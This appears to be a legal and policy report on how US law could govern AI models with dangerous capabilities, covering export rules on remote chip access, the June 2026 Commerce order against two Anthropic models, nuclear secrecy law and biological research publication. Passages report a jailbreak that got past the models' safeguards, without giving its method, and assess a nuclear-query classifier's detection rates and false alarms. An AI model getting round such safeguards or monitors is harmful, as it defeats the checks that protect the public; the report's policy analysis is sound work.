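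A new provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips and related items if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. It covers companies with their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance. One way for a chip to enter Commerce's strictest category is to score at least 4,800 units, and 2,500 chips with exactly that score would reach the limit, as would a smaller number of more powerful chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large customer between several buildings.

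The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts certain recipients headquartered in the United States. The Commerce Department is accepting comments on the whole rule until 19 January 2027.

When a Chinese company rents a server in Malaysia, no chip changes hands, so one could argue that access alone is not an export under the Export Control Reform Act. Section 744.24 partly avoids this problem by basing the licence requirement on the chip and, like the rules on weapons end uses, on what the seller knows about its use.

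The argument is harder to make for chips already installed. The rule can require a licence when a data centre switches to serving covered customers, even if the chips have not moved and the operator had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements significant but contestable. Congress could remove much of the doubt by amending the Act to explicitly cover remote access.

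The new rule controls computing power, not models. It may slow a Chinese company that wants to train a very large model, but someone running a published biological design tool on a few rented chips would be far below 12 million units.

### The diffusion rule and the five tests

| Test for a mandate | ECCN 4E091 (January 2025, never enforced) | Remote-access rule (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the AI model itself | Yes, but only closed weights above the threshold | No: it covers chips and related items |
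| Binds private developers without federal money or exports | No: there had to be an export, re-export or transfer abroad | No: it binds those who supply or hold the chips |
| Takes effect because of a model's biological capability | No: it depended on training computation and general benchmarks | No: it depends on computing power and the customer's headquarters |
| Requires testing or safeguards before a model's release | No: it required secure storage abroad, without any test of the model | No |
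| Gives a named agency enforcement powers with penalties | Yes: Commerce, which chose not to use them | Yes: Commerce |

Export law can still apply to private weights after the deletion of 4E091, because Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter. It did so over two Anthropic models in June 2026, when 4E091 was still in the regulations but unenforced.

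## What happened when Commerce applied export controls to a released model in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone that night. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Its stated concern was cyber misuse, not biology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected businesses, calls the requirement the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Commerce could try the same thing if a model's biological abilities alarmed it.

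### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying system. Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, describes Fable 5 as the public version, with safeguards that blocked or redirected risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and selected researchers.

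Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, raised the alarm. Its security researchers reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had seen exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also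 find.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, quotes its main demand. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

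This was an "is informed" letter, so the requirement applied immediately. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The letter did not restrict American users, who lost access to the models only because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company's older models stayed online.

### Partial relief and withdrawal

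The administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides began talking daily.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The approved organisations operated or defended critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, selected organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public still could not use Fable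 5. That makes sense if the aim was to help defenders first, but it shows that Commerce did not base access on the strength of a model's safeguards.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the commitments that Lutnick gave as his reasons, in a letter seen by Reuters:

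- Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm.
- It would cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that Commerce could bring back the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

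### The two provisions behind the order

Lutnick's first legal ground was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets Commerce require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries. Harvard Law Review names Russia, China and Venezuela among these countries.

His second ground was section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act. The section allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

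Both provisions apply only if there is an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, Commerce had never before the order treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Treating access to a model as an export was also new. The order needed that second step to affect ordinary customers, because Anthropic never sends them the model; they type a request, and a server returns an answer.

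### The case that Commerce had the power

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the legal authority plausible. He distinguishes three things Commerce might have wanted to control.

Export controls apply most easily to the model's weights, because the weights are plainly technology. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that this could have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

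The model's answers are a second possibility. Rozenshtein thinks some of them, such as answers that would help with a cyberattack, could arguably count as controlled technology, and Just Security's article takes the same view.

The third possibility is access to the running model, which is what the order restricted. Rozenshtein considers it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. He thinks Commerce would have to defend a complete ban on foreign access as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The order's legality would then depend partly on how well the filters worked, and the two sides disagreed about that.

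Rozenshtein published his article on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. His judgement therefore concerns export law in general, and he could not check the order's wording against the two provisions Lutnick cited.

Another argument concerns distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to claim that this risk makes access equivalent to handing over the technology. The risk is plausible, since Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way.

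### The case that it did not

Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument by comparing AI models with ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, though this is slow and difficult. Yet the EAR expressly exclude object code from the rule on deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

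Commerce's own advice on cloud computing is a larger obstacle. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce treated remote use of software as outside export controls when the customer received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website in June 2026, and companies had widely relied on them. An AI model running on Anthropic's servers looks much like the services in those opinions.

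Congress had also been considering a bill to fill this apparent gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had supported the bill. That support makes it harder for Commerce to claim that it obviously had the power already, but does not prove that it lacked the power, since an agency may ask for a law to remove doubt about a power it has.

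The third objection is that the order covered every foreign person in the world, including British and Canadian users, although section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported cyberattack abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services, but it found no precedent for requiring a licence for everyone on that basis. Commerce could reply that users can disguise where they are. That would be a reasonable argument for strict checks on customers, but a weaker one for blocking an engineer who works for Anthropic in its own offices and whose nationality the company knows.

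Another possible defence for Anthropic was the EAR's exclusion for published software, an argument that Harvard Law Review calls plausible. It seems the weakest of the objections, because Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 very widely but had not let anyone download and share the model.

Commerce's legal authority was strongest for restricting foreign access to the weights and weakest for restricting everyone else's use of a hosted model. The restriction on hosted use took the models offline.

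### Twelve questions from Congress

House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked 12 questions and requested answers by 26 June. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

Several of the members' questions were about evidence. They asked why Commerce saw an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, which tests supported that finding and who had run them. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had judged all of them by the same standard.

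The members also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what it would have to do to get the restriction lifted and who would decide. They asked whether Commerce had followed the part of section 4817 that requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology. Finally, they asked whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other developers or planned to.

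Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need their formal approval.

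That may be a sufficient answer for section 744.22, but it less clearly answers the question about section 4817, which has its own consultation process. If Commerce could skip that process by putting the control in a private letter, the process would protect companies only when Commerce chose to follow it.

Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of Commerce that tests AI models. The center's findings are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them with Anthropic's.

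### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington (*Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*). The San Jose company makes AI tools for litigators and employs Canadian software developers who work from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm.

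Legion asked the court to cancel the order and stop Commerce from enforcing it. In its complaint, Legion disputed that using a hosted model is an export. It also argued that a model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from control under a separate law on economic emergencies.

Its broadest argument relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency's use of any power of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the administration's emergency tariffs. The argument could apply to almost any attempt to regulate AI models under an older law, including an attempt aimed at biological weapons.

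The court never ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. Commerce can therefore send another such letter with no judgment for or against it, and the next company will be just as unsure whether to comply or sue. A firm that stands to lose customers every day has a strong reason to negotiate instead.

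### Who defended the order

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the most detailed public defence of the order. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official similarly complained that the company's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust.

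Anthropic had also given officials reason to take the danger seriously. When it introduced the first Mythos model in April, it gave only a limited group access because it considered the model's skill at finding security flaws too risky to distribute widely (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who thought the company had invited the order by describing its product as a munition. But Girnus also recalled that attempts to restrict exports of encryption software in the 1990s had mostly failed.

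If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks claimed, the government had good reason to act quickly, because attackers can use a model to do damage within hours and writing a regulation takes months.

### What the critics objected to

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but objected that it should do so through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything, because no company's safeguards are perfect.

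Others suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. Kahn reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness, and found it "cartoonish" either way. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

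The last point is the most damaging if Anthropic is right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could produce the same results, because blocking one of two equally capable models would do little for security. But the comparison is Anthropic's own, and the government has not published anything that would let an independent expert check it.

Rasser's criticism does not depend on anyone's motives. He accepts that the government's technical case may be sound, and objects that it had no standard way to test the claim and no remedy between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He wants Congress to create an agency that would review models for 30 days before release and could check an urgent claim within 72 hours. Its remedies would rise with the danger:

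| Finding | Remedy in Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Narrower access and more record-keeping |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

Under this scheme, the June dispute would have been about which row applied. The agency would have had to give its answer in writing, and a court could have reviewed it.

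The obvious difficulty is finding the expertise. Rasser would build the agency on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has completed more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 staff. He concedes that many AI safety specialists consider the centre too exposed to politics to regulate, so he proposes protected funding and fixed terms for its leaders.

### If the concern had been biology

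If a tester had found a way to make Fable 5 give a novice serious help with a dangerous virus, Commerce could have sent the same letter on the same evening, and Anthropic would probably have turned the model off just as quickly. No other federal power over biological weapons works that fast on a model already on sale.

Commerce might have had a better legal basis in the EAR's rules on biological weapons, which, unlike section 744.22, apply to every country. Relying on them would have removed the objection that the order covered too many countries, though Commerce would still have had to identify a risk of weapons work.

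Even so, a letter sent after a model's release would be a poor substitute for a rule on biological risk. The June letter worked only because Anthropic had kept the model's weights private.

The effect on Americans was also an accident. An American terrorist in Ohio would have lost access to Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic could not tell him apart from a foreign user. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider working out which of their users are foreign nationals. If AI developers learn to do this, the next letter could block foreign scientists from using a model while still letting all Americans, including dangerous ones, use it.

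Other developers could not tell from the June letters what they had to do. Lutnick did not say which capabilities a model must lack, which test would show that it lacks them, or how strong its safeguards must be. The uncertainty would be worse in biology than in cybersecurity. Cyber specialists can check whether a model has found a real software flaw, but biology researchers still disagree about how much a model's answers help someone in a laboratory.

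The order may still have made developers more careful. Ami Bera, a Democrat on the committee, asked Kessler how the government could make the next company show new models to officials before release, which is voluntary under a scheme set up by an executive order of 2 June. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

OpenAI's behaviour suggests either that the threat had some effect or that the government could get cooperation without one. On 26 June, the day of the partial relief, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, report that the company also agreed to let the administration screen the model's users. OpenAI described this as a short-term step, and its chief executive,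 Sam Altman, said publicly that he did not think the process was optimal. Such pressure can delay a release, but it gives developers a reason to satisfy whichever officials are in charge, and those officials may currently care about cyberattacks and ignore biological threats.

### The June order and the five tests

The table separates the 12 June order from the commitments Anthropic made to end it, because the commitments concerned future models.

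| Test for a mandate | Order of 12 June 2026 | Conditions of withdrawal, 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the AI model itself | Yes: it named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though Commerce's power to do this is untested | Yes: they cover Mythos, Fable and Anthropic's future models |
| Binds private developers without federal money or exports | No: it bound one company, and only over access by foreign persons | No: they apply only to Anthropic |
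| Takes effect because of a model's biological capability | No: the stated concern was cyber misuse | No: they refer to security risks in general |
| Requires testing or safeguards before a model's release | No: it came three days after release and required a licence | Partly: Anthropic must cooperate on protocols for future models, but Commerce has published no required test |
| Gives a named agency enforcement powers with penalties | Yes: Commerce, with civil and criminal penalties | Partly: Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement |

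Similar letters to other developers would make the order look more like a general rule, but none had become public by early December 2026. Some may exist, because Commerce delivers these letters privately and the June letter is known in detail only because reporters obtained a copy. Mayer Brown had suggested that Commerce instead publish an entry on the control list describing the models that worried it. Commerce did not do so in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

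## Could nuclear secrecy law serve as a model for biology?

Nuclear secrecy law gives the federal government power over dangerous information even when a private person worked it out without official help. No American law does the same for biology. Congress could pass such a law, but it would be imposing secrecy on a science that is already mostly public and that doctors use every day. Controls on a small amount of new data about dangerous pathogens look more workable than a biological version of the nuclear rules.

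### Secret from creation

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in 1946 and revised it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The U.S. Code's *§ 2014. Definitions* defines it as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. "Design" includes research data as well as blueprints. The definition excludes data the government has declassified or formally removed from the category.

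Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because, unlike most government secrets, it is secret without an official deciding to classify it. A physicist who privately works out an undisclosed feature of a nuclear bomb has, on the ordinary reading of the Atomic Energy Act, created Restricted Data. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal paper by two researchers at AI safety organisations, notes that the rule covers academic and private research as well as the government's own.

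Scientists started keeping nuclear secrets before the government did. Mark and Scher describe how physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers in 1940 to keep them from Nazi Germany. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Secrecy worked unusually well in this case, perhaps because so few laboratories were involved.

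The penalties depend on what a person intends or has reason to believe. The U.S. Code's *§ 2274. Communication of Restricted Data* applies to anyone who has the information, "lawfully or unlawfully". Someone who passes it on intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person only has reason to believe it will be used for either purpose. The next section punishes people who acquire Restricted Data with harmful intent.

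A separate provision, *42 USC 2277*, makes it a crime for current and former government employees, contractors and licensees to knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, whether or not they mean any harm. The government can also ask a court for an injunction to prevent a disclosure.

Prosecutors seldom use these offences, partly because a public trial could reveal more secrets. Mark and Scher give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the government arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli agent. Some contained Restricted Data, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead.

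Nuclear information is automatically secret at first, but the Energy Department can decide to declassify it. Since 1954 the test has been whether release would create an "undue risk" to national defence and security. The department keeps a running list of its decisions. The U.S. Code's *§ 2162* also lets officials return some information to the Restricted Data category after removing it.

The Department of Energy separately controls help for nuclear programmes abroad, even when it involves no secrets. Part 810 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires authorisation before Americans share certain nuclear technology or expertise with foreigners. The department has approved much of this assistance in advance for a list of countries and requires an application for the rest. Part 810 can also apply to sharing with foreign nationals inside the United States. Like the export rules,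 it exempts public information. An AI company would have to consider Part 810 before offering a specialised reactor-design assistant abroad, but not before offering a virology assistant.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The only court to directly consider whether born secrecy is compatible with the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press is the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Howard Morland had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, about how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government asked the court to block its publication. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same information in public sources.

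The government argued that scattered public facts can become a threat when someone selects and combines them. Judge Warren largely agreed. The article contained ideas he could not find in the public record, and he thought Morland's skill in selecting and combining material mattered even where the individual facts were public.

He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many specialists. But he believed the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one faster. This kind of help is very close to what AI researchers now call uplift.

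The Supreme Court refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Warren distinguished that case because the Papers were historical and no specific statute covered them, whereas Congress had expressly restricted nuclear weapons data. He also reasoned that an error in silencing the magazine could be corrected later, while an error in allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. He granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979.

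The comparison is powerful but dangerous as a general method. It lets the size of a possible disaster decide the case regardless of how likely the disaster is, and a government lawyer could make the same argument about almost any paper on a contagious virus. The Federation of American Scientists saw the connection at the time, warning in its brief that recombinant DNA, then a new technology, might one day produce means of destruction that scientists should not publish, while also raising policy questions the public needed to discuss.

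The injunction failed to keep the secret. In a second opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin recorded the magazine's argument that new articles had made the order pointless. According to EBSCO, a research database, the judge's answer to that argument was classified, and the defendants never got to read it. The Energy Department also classified a letter in which government laboratory physicists listed public sources for the supposed secret, but seven newspapers then printed it.

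Mark and Scher report that the government dropped the case after another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a further letter about the bomb. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* dates Morland's article to November 1979. In its introduction to that issue, The Progressive wrote that the article contained some technical errors and that the attempt to suppress it had revealed far more technical information than the article did.

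No appeal court ruled on the injunction, and the decision does not bind other courts. Born secrecy remains law, but courts have not settled whether the government may use it to stop a private person from publishing private work. The Supreme Court might uphold born secrecy for nuclear weapons and still reject a similar rule for a field with less history of secrecy.

### Could a chatbot's answer be Restricted Data?

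An AI model's answer could probably be Restricted Data if it contained secret weapons design information, because the definition depends on the subject of the data, not who produced it. This would be true even if the developer had trained the model only on public text, because under Judge Warren's reasoning a new combination of public facts can still be secret, and language models combine facts. The export rules are less strict here because they exclude published information.

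An AI model's answer that repeats declassified facts is not Restricted Data. It is less clear whether an answer that is new but wrong would be, since the Act covers "all data concerning" weapons design and does not require the data to be accurate. Only someone who already knew the secret could check whether the answer was right.

An AI model could not be liable under the Atomic Energy Act, because the Act's list of legal persons includes people, companies and governments but not software. A user who asked the model for restricted nuclear information in order to help a foreign weapons programme could be guilty of trying to acquire it, even if the model refused.

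A developer that had no idea its model could produce such an answer would probably lack both the intent and the "reason to believe" that the main offence requires. As with the export rules on weapons end uses, that would change if the developer found such a user through its own monitoring and did nothing. The offence is still more lenient than the strict civil liability for unlicensed exports.

The offence for government contractors might be easier to apply to a developer because it does not require harmful intent. Large AI companies sell to federal agencies, so some plausibly qualify as contractors. The company would still have to communicate the data "knowingly", and it probably does not knowingly communicate an answer that no employee has seen.

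The law might also cover publishing a model's weights. The main offence applies to any document, model, instrument or information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. Congress presumably had physical models in mind in 1954, but the government could argue that "information" is broad enough to include weights containing bomb designs. Nobody has tested this argument, and a court would have to decide whether weights "incorporate" a secret that users can extract only by asking the right questions. If officials learned in time that weights contained such designs, they could ask a court to stop the release.

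### The government's nuclear classifier

A private company cannot easily test its model for nuclear secrets, since its staff may not be allowed to know what they are looking for. Anthropic therefore began working in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and for preventing their spread. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Anthropic's model, Claude, in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that President Biden issued a memorandum in October 2024 calling for agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

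In August 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced a classifier that sorts nuclear conversations into worrying and harmless ones. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share them with Anthropic. Anthropic built the classifier from the list, wrote artificial conversations to test it and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Because the conversations were artificial, NNSA did not have to reveal secrets and Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' messages.

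In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Of all its labels, 96.2% were correct. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

These results are good but less conclusive than they look. The three percentages are consistent only if roughly three quarters of the prompts were dangerous, which leaves about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. A filter that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations could classify 80 of them without a mistake. In real use almost all conversations are harmless, so even a low error rate would produce many false alarms for each genuine case.

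Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of real traffic. During conflict in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, although the testers were using deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful spy would avoid.

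The industry has continued this work through the Frontier Model Forum's AI-Nuclear Workstream. The Forum, an association of leading AI companies, draws on its members and on outside nuclear experts, and releases material only after specialists have reviewed it. This caution makes sense, but outsiders will have little way to judge whether later filters are better.

The cooperation was voluntary, and Anthropic offered the method to other developers. So even in nuclear weapons, where Congress has made the information itself secret, no rule required a developer to test its model or install the filter. The secrecy law helped indirectly, because it had left the government with experts who knew exactly what to look for. Biology also has excellent experts, but they have no official list of secrets to check a model against.

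### What the government can classify in biology

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs ordinary classification. It lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. They must also be able to identify the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. The order expressly covers information about developing, producing or using weapons of mass destruction, so a study of a biological agent at a federal defence laboratory can be classified.

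If a biotechnology start-up used its own money to find a way to make a virus more contagious, officials could not classify the result merely because it was frightening. They could not classify an AI company's model for that reason either. Under a narrow exception in patent law, the government can keep some private inventions secret when an inventor applies for a patent, but a researcher can avoid this by not applying.

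Federal funding does not by itself make research secret. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, set the policy that fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, agencies must do so by classifying it, and they may not restrict unclassified results unless a statute provides for it. Executive Order 13526 prohibits officials from classifying basic scientific research unless it is clearly related to national security.

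The 1985 policy gives scientists a choice between open and classified work, with very little in between. It is easy to understand, and it protects researchers from officials who want to suppress awkward results informally. But it does not suit biology that is too dangerous to publish in full but too useful to restrict to people with security clearances.

### The bird flu papers

That weakness became public in 2011. Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used to model human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. The National Institutes of Health had helped to fund both projects and asked its advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity,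 to review the papers before publication.

In late 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It wanted the government to find a way to give those details to scientists who needed them. The board had no power to censor the papers, and the government had not classified the research.

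In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The authors had clarified their results, including how dangerous the altered viruses were, and the majority no longer thought the papers gave immediate practical help to someone planning an attack. The board had also heard more about how the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The government had found no workable way to share the missing details with only some scientists. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

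People still disagree about whether the final decision was right. Six members of the board were unconvinced by Fouchier's revised paper, and publication was not necessarily safe just because no one has used either paper in an attack. The case is better evidence about the limits of classification. Journal editors, reviewers and colleagues had read both papers before the board saw them, so classification would have come too late to keep the papers secret. It also could not have bound the team that worked in another country.

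The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to the American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence. American export rules would usually have exempted a paper on its way to publication.

Under a born-secret law for biology, Kawaoka's team would have had to treat its results as secret from the day it obtained them, and a named agency would have decided whether to release them. But the scientists would first have had to recognise that the law covered their work. A physicist generally knows when a calculation concerns a bomb, but a virologist studying how flu adapts to mammals may not know whether a result is dangerous until the experiment is over.

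### Free speech limits

A law that forbade scientists to publish certain biology would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional. Under the Pentagon Papers case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher think the government would struggle to meet this standard for restrictions on AI research because the worst harms remain speculative. It would have a stronger case against a complete and tested recipe for a pandemic virus, which would be closer to Morland's article, but most of the biology papers that cause worry are several steps short of such a recipe.

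A licence for releasing AI models would face an easier test. Mark and Scher classify it as an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if the scheme has four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission;
- prompt decisions;
- access to the courts;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic would have done badly on the first, since Commerce never published a standard.

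Lawyers disagree about model weights mainly because of a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, challenged export controls on his encryption program. A federal judge held that his code was speech. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* explains that an appeals panel also ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The rehearing was never completed because the government had relaxed the rules, so the case, like *Progressive*, ended without a final appellate decision.

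An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, while weights serve only as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher agree, and expect courts to protect the readable algorithms used in training more than the billions of numbers that training produces. Another Lawfare article argues that language models are "pure speech", since developers make them out of human expression. But it sets aside protein-folding models and assumes that they get the same protection as other scientific data.

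The machine-instruction argument is more persuasive for model weights on their own than for biological design tools, because academics often publish these tools with papers that explain how they work. A court might well see a ban on releasing such a tool as a restriction on scientific communication, even if it would not see a ban on releasing a company's commercial chatbot that way.

Mark and Scher would treat a chatbot as a tool that people use to speak, and they accept that even instructions for a biological weapon would count as speech. Salib argues in a law review article that the outputs of complex models are not anyone's protected speech. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the technology policy group TechFreedom, takes the opposite view. It criticises one of the first judges to consider the question, who was not convinced that "words strung together by an LLM" are speech.

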